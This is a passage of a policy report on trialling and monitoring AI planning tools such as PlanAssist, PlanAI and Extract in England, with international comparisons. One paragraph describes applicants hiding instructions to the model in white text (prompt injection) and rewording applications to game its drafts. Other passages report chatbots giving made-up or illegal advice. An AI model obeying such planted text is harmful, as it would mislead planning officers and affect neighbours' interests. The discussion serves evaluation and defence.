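Councils that volunteer for PlanAssist may well have keener managers and better digital records than average, which would make the tool look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. Or they may have volunteered because they were overwhelmed. As the queueing example in the last section showed, an overloaded department can gain far more from the same saving than one with time to spare. Councils vary enormously in how well they keep up with their work. According to *Planning applications in England*, the share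 of "other" applications (mostly householder ones) that authorities decided by the legal deadline, without agreed extensions, ranged from 11 to 96 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, even excluding outliers.

Picking councils that differ from one another helps the ministry find faults, but it does not make their results nationally representative. Five of the 15 beta councils are London boroughs, although London made only 18 per cent of England's planning decisions in that quarter. None is in the East of England, which made 13 per cent. Ashford appears to be the only small district council in the beta, although such councils handle planning in much of rural England. London also approves a smaller share of applications than any other region, 81 per cent compared with 87 per cent nationally, so the beta will probably contain an unusually high share of refusals. The ministry can partly correct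 for this by weighting each region's results, but it cannot weight a region that has no council in the trial.

### PlanAI beyond Cambridge

In planning, the best evidence on how well results apply elsewhere comes from PlanAI, a tool that Greater Cambridge Shared Planning developed with the University of Liverpool to summarise comments on draft plans.

In the first trial, in January 2025, planning officers and PlanAI separately summarised the responses to three consultations. The officers took 18.5 hours, and PlanAI took 16 minutes. The consultations received 320 submissions, according to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025), so the officers spent an average of about three and a half minutes on each.

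Summarising was a small part of the job. *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, a set of questions and answers by the tool's developers and the planning service (Green, Lord and colleagues), puts the officers' total time at 65 hours, including processing and responding to the submissions. Cutting 18.5 of those hours to 16 minutes reduces the total by 28 per cent. The Local Government Association's case study, *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*, describes the same reduction as a saving of over 60 per cent, which matches neither the 28 per cent saved on the whole job nor the 99 per cent saved on summarising.

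The case study also includes a forecast for a full local plan, which attracts about 9,500 comments and can take up to 450 officer days to process. The forecast is that PlanAI will do "the same task" in under an hour. At the officers' speed in the trial, summarising 9,500 comments would take about 75 days, so most of the 450 days would remain even if PlanAI did all the summarising. Officers also still read every comment, according to the case study.

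The evidence on quality is weaker. Green and colleagues report that the planning service independently compared the two sets of summaries and found no noticeable difference in quality. They say that PlanAI captures all points effectively and is designed so that it cannot miss key points or mislead. But the planning service helped to design the tool, and two of its staff are among the document's five authors.

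Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, a sample of the evaluation, prints five pairs of summaries, each with one by an officer and one by PlanAI. Three pairs match fairly well. In another, PlanAI expanded SPD to "Spatial Planning Document", although the consultation was about supplementary planning documents. In the remaining pair, the officer's summary records a complaint that one section hardly deals with the need to improve the existing hospital, while PlanAI's lists five criticisms of earlier paragraphs and doesn't mention that section. The officers may have recorded one long letter as several separate comments, in which case PlanAI missed nothing. Either way, this pair is hard to reconcile with the claim that the summaries differed only in small ways or because PlanAI had added points.

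The ministry then paid for trials in Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region to test whether the tool could match its earlier speed, accuracy and quality elsewhere. According to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), the authorities ran the tool on recent and older consultations and reported how long earlier ones had taken by hand. Officers reviewed the summaries.

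Most of the time saving carried over. MHCLG reported efficiency gains of around 90 per cent across the five authorities, and many of them agreed that PlanAI helped them summarise responses. A 90 per cent saving is large, but it leaves about seven times as much work as the 99 per cent saving in Cambridge. Some of that difference may come from what each authority counted.

Other things did not carry over as well. In Greenwich, PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some reports on the main themes did not show how many people had raised each issue until the team adjusted the tool. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool until its output was usable.

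That preparation can cancel much of the saving. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 people. If each comment took three and a half minutes, one officer would need nearly five weeks to summarise them all by hand. Preparation that took an officer two to three weeks would use up about half of that time. But councils have to do some of the preparation anyway, and they should need less of it the second time.

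The trial was partly meant to test accuracy, but the ministry gave no accuracy figure for the five authorities. The results therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion, that PlanAI summarises quickly in different places. Trying it in Greenwich was also worthwhile, because tests on Cambridge's neatly separated policies alone might never have revealed the problem with overlapping ones.

### Judges who went back to old habits

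Officers may use a tool differently in its third year than in its third month. In 2011, for example, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, though releases rose only a little. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. An evaluation that ended soon after the law took effect would have overstated its lasting effect.

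If planning officers in one department gradually stop using PlanAssist, the department loses the time savings but avoids the tool's mistakes. If officers in another department keep using it but gradually stop checking its output, that department saves more time but more mistakes reach residents. A manager who looks only at speed would think the first department was failing and the second was doing well.

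A longer trial would catch some of this, and the beta's 12 months are much better than the alpha's six. But people who know a ministry is evaluating them may stay careful for as long as the evaluation lasts.

### Skills that officers stop practising

Officers may also get worse at the work the tool does for them. The study researchers cite most often on this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

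Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 points). Such a quick fall is surprising because the doctors were experienced.

Critics have offered other explanations. The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have had fewer growths to find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been tired. The results with AI partly support the critics. In the second period, doctors who used AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it three months earlier.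 Lost skill cannot easily explain that if the system was helping them, so the workload or the patients had probably changed too.

The study is a reason to look for skill loss in planning, but it does not prove that it will happen. Planning officers read and weigh documents rather than spot growths in a moving image, and they may keep their skills by reviewing drafts.

The greater risk is probably to people who have not yet joined the profession. Every officer in the 2026 trials learned to assess an application without PlanAssist. A graduate who starts in 2028 may never write an officer's report from scratch, and no trial of a few months can show how well she will spot a missing policy after five years. Councils' spending choices could add to this risk. Benali Hamdache, an Islington councillor and London Assembly member, told the Assembly's planning committee that he had asked how Islington's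 planners hoped to spend their extra fee income. Osley reports that the answer was "technology rather than people".

### The version that councils tested

The tool will also change. PlanAssist runs on Gemini, and Google was already testing version 4 of that model in autumn 2026, according to OKdiario. AI companies eventually withdraw old models, so councils cannot keep using the tested version forever.

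Buyers could easily misunderstand what model PlanAI uses, because descriptions of it conflict. MHCLG Digital and the Local Government Association both call it a bespoke model trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. Green and colleagues, who include its developers, write that they adapted an existing model instead of designing their own, and that PlanAI uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. If they are right, OpenAI and Microsoft decide when the underlying model changes, and the five later authorities may not have used the same model as Cambridge.

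A new model usually makes fewer mistakes, but it may make different ones. Suppose the old version gets 50 out of 1,000 applications seriously wrong. The new version corrects 35 of these, repeats the other 15 and makes 25 new mistakes, so the total falls to 40. But suppose officers had learned that the old version often got corner plots wrong, and checked those carefully. They have no reason to check as carefully where the new mistakes occur. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that, for this reason, an update that makes an AI system more accurate can leave the person and the system performing worse together.

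If the ministry refused updates, the old version's 50 mistakes would continue. It makes more sense for the ministry to treat each new model as a partly new tool, test it again and tell officers what has changed.

### One mistake in 300 councils

Planning officers make mistakes too, but different officers make different ones. If an officer in Rochdale wrongly believes that a policy forbids flat-roofed dormers, homeowners in Rochdale suffer until a colleague or an inspector corrects her. If PlanAssist makes a similar mistake about a national policy, every council that uses it may receive the same bad advice at once. Mike Kiely noticed that one bidder's prototype tended to look for reasons to refuse. The same tendency in one officer would affect a few hundred applications a year, but in a tool that every council used, it could affect every application.

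A mistake that every council makes is also harder to recognise. An architect who works in two areas will complain if their councils treat similar dormers differently, but if every council refuses them, she will probably conclude that the rules have changed. After a few years, many of the precedents that the ministry wants PlanAssist to find will have started as PlanAssist drafts, so the tool could cite its own past mistakes as support for new ones.

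An advantage of national use is that once somebody finds a mistake in the shared tool, the developers can correct it for everyone, whereas training 300 planning teams to stop making the same mistake would take years. Whether a shared tool is safer therefore depends largely on how quickly somebody notices its mistakes. A trial in three councils cannot test how quickly that would happen in national use, because it has no national system for noticing mistakes.

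### Longer letters from objectors

The public's behaviour has changed during the trials. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, quotes Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, on complaints to councils about matters that include planning objections. Evans says these complaints used to run to about two pages, but most are now around ten times as long, and the longest she knows of is 200 pages. They often cite laws and court cases, some from other countries and some invented. Her figures are impressions from council lawyers, who see the worst cases, and not a count of letters about loft conversions.

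A large volume of AI-generated submissions can stop a planning department's other work. ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* describes a rural Estonian municipality that received very long submissions about planned wind farms. Its head, Madis Koit, said that officials had to answer hundreds of AI-generated questions before they could proceed, and that other work stopped. Householder cases will rarely attract anything similar, because a rear extension is far less controversial than a wind farm. But Nissa Shahid of Arup told the London Assembly committee that people had sent large numbers of AI-written responses to Greater Cambridge, the English planning service that helped to create PlanAI.

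This could make PlanAssist more useful than it was in the trial, because reading 20 pages in seconds saves more time than reading two. It could also make the tool less accurate, because a long letter gives it more chances to miss the one point that matters. Doug Haycock, a planning lawyer, writes that people who used to sign one joint letter can now easily submit nearly the same letter many times. He also writes that 100 poor arguments carry little weight, while a single good one can affect the decision. The number of letters that raise an issue, which PlanAI's developers recently adjusted their tool to show, is therefore becoming less informative.

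The Planning Inspectorate has issued three versions of its guidance on AI use in submissions in two years. In September 2024 it asked people to declare which AI tools they had used and to label the content. In February 2026 it replaced the labels with a short statement and made each party responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated material. Under the guidance of 23 September 2026, people must state what they used AI for, identify the passages or images it affected, describe how they checked them and accept responsibility for their accuracy. If several experts contribute to a document, each who used AI should make a separate declaration. The guidance also asks objectors to keep their submissions focused, because overuse of AI can stop an inspector from understanding the main points.

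The guidance has no legal force, though someone who misuses AI may have to pay the other side's costs. It covers only the Inspectorate's own cases, so it doesn't apply to a neighbour's letter to the council. People no longer have to name the AI tool they used, which makes the declaration simpler but removes one way for the Inspectorate to find out whether a popular product repeatedly produces the same fake court case.

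Some councils have their own rules for applicants. North Norfolk requires them to declare their use of AI and warns of "AI-driven bulking", according to Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications*. Mid Devon District Council warns in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* that wordy AI content can delay decisions. These rules may discourage careless use, but the applicants who declare using AI will mostly be the honest ones.

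### Applications written for the tool

Applicants may also adapt to the tool, and a small trial is especially unlikely to show this. Architects gain nothing by studying a prototype that three councils are testing on past cases, but once 300 councils use it, a company could sell homeowners advice on what to write to get a favourable draft.

Chris de Gruben of the consultancy Artefact told the London Assembly committee that his firm had already built virtual planning committees for every local authority, so that a developer could enter a scheme and see how councillors would probably decide. Officers now decide householder applications, so a loft conversion company would want to simulate the officer's software instead. It could give its drawings and design statement to a version of Gemini, ask for an assessment, and revise them until the result was approval.

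Some of these revisions would be good for everyone. If the company discovers that the dormer overlooks a garden and moves the window, the neighbour benefits. But if it discovers that the phrase "respects the established character of the street" makes a favourable draft more likely, it can add the phrase without changing the building. The tool's recommendations would then become less reliable, although the software had not changed. A dishonest applicant might even hide instructions to the model in a document, for instance in white text on a white page, which is known as prompt injection. PlanAssist's developers can test for hidden text in the alpha, but they cannot find out then which phrases applicants will learn to use in 2029.

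### Monitoring after roll-out

The ministry could detect many of these problems by having experts check a random sample of drafts from across the country every year. If one draft in 500 contains a certain kind of serious error, a sample of 1,500 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The ministry should take a few drafts from each council, because of the clustering described above. Five from each of 300 councils would provide as much information as about 1,250 independent cases, compared with fewer than 300 if all 1,500 came from the 15 beta councils.

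At an hour per draft, the audit would take one planner roughly a working year. In the example used in earlier sections, PlanAssist saves about an hour and three-quarters on each application, which would come to about 265,000 hours a year nationally. The audit would use about half of 1 per cent of that, so the time it takes is a weak reason for not doing it.

Complaints and reports from officers would help to find faults that the sample misses, but not to estimate how common those faults are. Drug regulators make the same distinction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. People report only what they notice and have time to write down. In planning, complaints, like appeals, would probably reveal a larger share of the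 mistaken refusals than of the mistaken approvals.

To measure skill loss and the tool's continuing effect, the ministry could permanently withhold the draft from a random 2 per cent of applications. Officers would assess about 3,000 a year without help. A blind panel could compare a sample of those reports with ones written using the tool, and with unaided reports from earlier years. If the share of unaided reports with a serious fault rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the panel would need to read about 430 from each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The country has enough cases for that, but no single council does. New officers would also get some practice at writing reports themselves. Applicants in the 2 per cent might wait longer than others, but no longer than everyone did before the tool was introduced.

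Other changes need different checks:

| Possible change | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Officers use the tool less | Share of applications on which officers open the draft, by council and month | A steady fall after the first few months |
| Officers check less carefully | Replayed cases with planted errors, every six months | Officers catch fewer errors, while reviews get quicker |
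| A new model makes new mistakes | The same fixed set of past applications, run on the old and new versions | Errors on cases that the old version got right, even if the total falls |
| One mistake spreads nationally | Reasons for refusal in drafts, compared across councils | The same unusual reason appears in many councils within weeks |
| Objections get longer | Length and similarity of letters, with summaries checked against a sample of originals | Summaries of long letters omit more relevant points |
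| Applicants write for the tool | Applications run again with the applicant's wording changed but the drawings left alone | The recommendation changes when only the words have changed |

The developers should add new cases to the fixed set each year, since applications from 2026 will become less like current ones over time. They should also keep part of the set secret from the people who improve the tool, for the same reason as with Camden's past applications.

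Much of this depends on councils recording data in the same way. In November 2026 the government opened a consultation on a compulsory data standard for planning applications, with replies due by 30 December and new rules planned for mid-2027. According to Landlord Knowledge (2026), the standard would cover about 97 per cent of application types, and publishing data in this format would make councils' approval rates and delays easier to compare. The first version would specify the information that applicants provide. To monitor PlanAssist, the ministry would also need councils to record whether an officer saw a draft, which version of the tool produced it and what the officer changed. If councils start recording this only after the national offer at the end of 2027, there will be no earlier figures from most of the country for comparison.

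## Who decides that a tool moves to the next stage, and have trials stopped any?

Trials have stopped several public-sector AI tools. Amsterdam dropped a system for screening welfare applications after testing it on live cases, and Britain's welfare department abandoned at least six prototypes. The ministry that pays for PlanAssist, a tool for England's planning system, also decides whether it moves to the next stage. Six weeks into the alpha, and months before any results appeared, ministers gave a date for the national roll-out.

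### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

A decision point is only meaningful if it can stop a tool from moving to the next stage. The team has to set its measures and thresholds before it sees the results, someone has to be free to stop the project, and outsiders need enough published evidence to check the decision.

Suppose the ministry will extend PlanAssist only if no more than 5 per cent of its drafts contain a serious fault. Experts check 200 drafts and find eight faulty ones, or 4 per cent. That is below the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above it. The ministry could reasonably proceed on the best estimate, or test more drafts because it wants to be confident of meeting the limit. It has to choose between these rules before the experts report, because afterwards everyone will know which rule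 gives the answer they want.

The ministry also has to limit the number of attempts. If the true rate is 7 per cent, the tool still has about a one in six chance of passing a test of 200 drafts by luck. If the ministry tests up to four fresh samples and goes ahead the first time the tool passes, that chance rises to about a half. Retesting is reasonable when the developers have fixed something since the last test, as long as the ministry reports every attempt.

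The person who decides must be able to accept the consequences of stopping the project, but doesn't have to be independent of it. Stopping is hard for a minister who has promised a national launch, or for officials who have worked on a tool for two years. The supplier has even less reason to recommend it. Published evidence helps because it makes a bad decision to continue more embarrassing.

### Extract's targets

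The team behind Extract set its accuracy targets before involving any users. It wanted to know whether the technique worked well enough to justify building a product. According to Boring Magic, the team published the brief and the criteria on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. UKAuthority's *i.AI and MHCLG develop AI tool for rapid processing of planning data* reported that councils would test Extract only once i.AI had established that it could do the job.

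MHCLG published the results in June 2025 and said that they exceeded the initial criteria:

| What i.AI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected text fields that Extract filled in | 100% |
| Dates that were correct | 94% |
| Traced boundaries that overlapped the human-drawn shape by at least 80% | 90% |
| Boundary centres within 10% of the shape's diameter from the right place | 82% |

The location result cannot have exceeded an initial criterion, because the team replaced its original 15-metre limit during the work. The new measure is more lenient for shapes more than 150 metres across and stricter for smaller ones. A Conservation Area 800 metres wide could be 80 metres out of place and still pass, while a group of trees 50 metres across could be only five metres out.

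These scores were a poor guide to Extract's performance on other documents. In May 2025, UKAuthority described the test set as a representative collection of Article 4 Directions. When i.AI later tested Extract on 413 documents, it estimated that only 40 to 58 per cent of Article 4 drafts would overlap the human-drawn area by at least 80 per cent.

Part of the gap arose because i.AI changed what it measured. The earlier figure of 90 per cent almost certainly covered shape alone. Even a perfectly drawn circle overlaps the true one by only 77 per cent if it is misplaced by a tenth of its diameter, and 18 per cent of the boundaries were further out than that. The later test measured shape and position together. If errors in shape and position were unrelated, about 74 per cent of the earlier drafts would have been right on both (0.90 × 0.82), still far above the later test's 40 to 58 per cent.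 The rest of the gap probably arose because the later documents were harder and the developers had spent 12 weeks improving Extract on the earlier set.

The targets applied to Extract's move into alpha, not to its release to every council. *Extract evaluation* defines a good draft but sets no minimum share of good drafts for release. Keir Starmer had promised the tool to all councils by spring 2026 before i.AI ran that evaluation. When a reader of the ministry's June 2025 post asked for a comparison of planners working with and without Extract, Gavin Edwards replied for the team that it would publish an evaluation showing the tool's "benefits and weaknesses". It did, but by then the findings could hardly affect whether the ministry offered Extract to councils, though they could help councils decide how to use it.

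A separate threshold for each document type might have led to a partial release, with Conservation Areas first and Article 4 Directions held back until those drafts improved. The argument for releasing everything is that an officer can discard a bad draft and lose only a few minutes. That is a fair argument if officers recognise bad drafts, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Assessment panels and public records

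British government has a formal decision point called a service assessment. A panel of specialists from outside the team, in fields including design, user research and technology, questions the team and rates the service against the 14 points of the government's Service Standard. Central government teams normally have an assessment at the end of alpha, before public beta, and before going live. The panel can send them back to do more work, and the government publishes the panels' reports.

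The 14 points cover matters such as understanding users, protecting privacy and publishing performance data. None sets a minimum accuracy for an AI tool's output or addresses how many errors its users catch. A good panel could raise both issues, but a team could meet the Standard without resolving them. MHCLG's *Extract unlocking England's planning data* (2026) describes the "less glamorous but essential steps" before launch, including an accessibility audit and approvals for privacy and security. Councils need those checks, but they don't show how many boundaries are in the right place.

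The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the government's form for telling the public who owns such a tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses, how people review its output and what could go wrong. Since 2024 central departments have had to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. PlanAssist meets the first criterion because it recommends whether to approve a homeowner's application. Councils don't have to publish records, so the public would see one only if the ministry published it.

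Departments use the form to report how well a tool performs, but it sets no minimum standard, and they can complete it without anyone approving the tool. Departments have also been slow to use it. The Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

MHCLG's *A design history and weeknotes for Extract planning data* is a less formal record, in which the team documented the changes it made during the alpha. Another team can learn more from notes like these than from a completed form, because the notes show what went wrong and what the developers tried next.

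### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's trial is the clearest example of live testing leading a public body to drop a tool. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation, and hoped to investigate fewer people as a result. MIT Technology Review reported on the trial with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

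The model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. To measure bias, the developers compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. In tests on past cases, it did so more often for applicants with a migrant background. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, and most of the difference disappeared.

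In 2023 the city ran Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 live applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that needed it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, had supported the project but ended it later that year.

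If Amsterdam had tested its model only on past applications, it would probably have concluded that the developers had fixed the bias. The correction worked on one set of past cases but failed on new applicants, and the same could happen to PlanAssist if it were tuned on Camden's 100 applications. Amsterdam could reach a clear decision because it compared one group of applicants with another and the model with the city's own caseworkers, whereas PlanAssist's published results include neither comparison.

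Advocates for welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check before the pilot because they objected to any use of an algorithm to look for suspicious applicants. The pilot could show whether the model was accurate and fair by the city's chosen measure, but even a better result would not have settled whether the city should use such a model.

### Prototypes that disappeared

The Department for Work and Pensions has also stopped AI projects, but it has said much less about why. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had abandoned at least six (*AI prototypes for UK welfare system dropped as officials lament 'false starts'*). One, A-cubed, was meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work, and another, Aigent, was meant to speed up disability benefit payments.

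Officials spoke of frustrations and of the difficulty of making such tools reliable, testing them thoroughly and getting them to work at scale. This could mean that the model gave wrong answers, that a computer system could not supply the data, or that a good prototype would have cost too much. The department was right to stop projects that weren't working, but there is no useful public detail on why it dropped Aigent, so another department that wants to speed up benefit payments could repeat the same mistake.

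### GOV.UK Chat and MyCity

The Government Digital Service ran its early trials in small steps for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. It first checked answers internally, then invited about 1,000 people to try the chatbot, and published the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment: GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Nearly 70 per cent of those who responded found the answers useful. But some answers were made up, and the team concluded that the answers overall were not accurate enough for a site where people expect the facts to be right.

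Some users also dismissed the warning that the chatbot could be wrong, because they trusted anything on GOV.UK. In an ordinary satisfaction survey, their confidence would have counted in the tool's favour. Although most users liked the chatbot, the Government Digital Service kept it out of general use and worked on its accuracy. A ministry relying on acceptance rates might not have done the same. In November 2024 the Service began a larger trial, open to up to 15,000 business users.

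New York City did much the opposite. It put a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023, labelled it a beta and let anyone use it. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested it and reported the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. According to the chatbot's answers, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

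The city strengthened its warnings but left the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, defended this as the normal way to develop technology. In January 2026, almost two years after the errors became public, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down, citing its cost and poor performance.

New York called its chatbot a "beta" with no visible end point, so the label worked mainly as a disclaimer. The chatbot's users also couldn't easily catch its mistakes, because a shopkeeper who asks whether she may refuse cash doesn't know the answer. A planning officer usually knows the rules, so the same error rate would do less harm in PlanAssist, provided she reads the draft carefully.

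### What the law requires of a live trial

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing a high-risk system on real people. Under Article 60, the developer must send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the developer can normally treat the plan as approved. The developer must also register the test, get informed consent from participants, and make sure somebody can reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six if it explains why.

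Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them in use can stay aware of automation bias and can ignore or override the output. It does not require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. A training session and an on-screen warning might therefore satisfy much of the article, although warnings had no detectable effect on the European recruiters and bankers described earlier.

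Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not seem to cover Article 60, which is in a different part of the Act that was due to apply from August 2026. But until the high-risk duties begin, a developer has little reason to use Article 60's special testing procedure, because it can put the system into ordinary use without meeting those duties.

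Neither article would be likely to apply to PlanAssist, even if England were in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so it would cover a new Smart Check. The list does not include planning, and permission to build a dormer is not that kind of benefit. If Article 60 did apply, the 12-month beta would just fit within the maximum length. Consent would be harder to get, because the neighbour has as much at stake as the applicant and might refuse.

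In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set the rules for federal agencies. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human oversees that decision. Before using such a tool, an agency must assess its likely effects and test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. The agency must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their tools into compliance or stop using them.

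The memorandum lets an agency run a pilot without meeting all of these requirements if the pilot is limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks it. The agency should still follow the requirements where practicable and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. The EU instead adds conditions to live trials because they expose real people to a system that may not work. The American approach makes it easier to learn from small trials, but it relies on the chief AI officer to end a pilot on time. A chatbot that spent more than two years in "beta" would be hard to describe as a pilot of limited length.

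M-25-21 does not bind city or county governments, which handle most American planning, so it would not have applied to MyCity. The rules might well apply if a federal agency used a similar tool to decide permits, because an officer who approves most of the tool's recommendations unchanged is arguably using them as a principal basis for her decisions.

The nearest rule in England comes from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people safeguards, including the right to contest the result, when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement". An officer who compares the draft with the drawings is clearly meaningfully involved, but one who approves it after 40 seconds might not be, and a court would have to decide that. The Act does not require councils to test their officers' review before relying on it.

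### A date for the national roll-out

On 17 June 2026 the government said in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that if the tool succeeded, it would be "rolled out nationwide by 2027". A note at the end of the release reads "from 2027", which could mean up to a year later. The ministry had at most six weeks of testing on which to base either date.

Others sounded more certain than the ministry. Marc Warner, the head of Faculty, said in the same release that the companies and the government "will help cut approval times on simple renovations in half". Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* reported that the government planned national availability from 2027, but did not mention that this depended on the trials. A council leader who read only that article could reasonably have assumed that the decision was already made.

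The ministry had started preparing for national use even earlier, asking for plans to extend PlanAssist before anyone had tested it with councils. MHCLG's invitation to tender had sections on the "Move to Production" and on support before and after the tool went live. Asking about this early makes sense, since a prototype that cannot run securely in 300 councils is of little use, and a second competition would take months.

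Two days after the press release, MHCLG Digital replied that any step beyond a 12-month extension, including a national roll-out in 2027, "will depend on the evidence we gather". In October the government added that councils would not have to use the tool, according to OKdiario. The government had therefore said from the start that the roll-out was conditional, but it did not say what result would make it stop, so nobody outside the ministry can check whether PlanAssist met the conditions for moving to beta.

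The timetable will make a refusal harder, because the beta is due to end around the deadline for the national offer. If the three groups of councils started in January, May and September 2027, and a national offer took six months to prepare, the ministry would have to begin preparing in July. By then the first group would have used PlanAssist for six months and the second for two, and the third would not have started. The ministry could still call off the offer in December, but it would already have paid for the preparations and told councils to expect the offer.

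A deadline for deciding whether to launch PlanAssist would put the same pressure on the project as a launch date, without assuming that the decision will be yes. The ministry could promise to publish the results and its decision by a certain month, and set a launch date only if it decides to go ahead. There are good reasons to name a date. The Public Accounts Committee complained that government pilots rarely led to anything, and a deadline gives officials and suppliers a reason to finish. If PlanAssist works as well as the October figures suggest, each extra year of testing also keeps homeowners waiting longer than they need to.

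It could also ask people outside the project, such as the Evaluation Taskforce, to judge the results against thresholds it has already published. Ministers would still decide, since they answer to Parliament. If they overruled the advice, they would have to explain why in public.

Making the tool voluntary leaves part of the decision to individual councils. A cautious council can wait and learn from the others. But a council that has left planning posts empty, expecting PlanAssist to do some of the work, may not have enough officers by 2028 to manage without it. Councils also need evidence from places like their own. If the ministry published fault rates and time savings for each of the 15 beta councils before opening the national offer, a planning manager in a rural district could look at Cumberland's results instead of relying on a national average.
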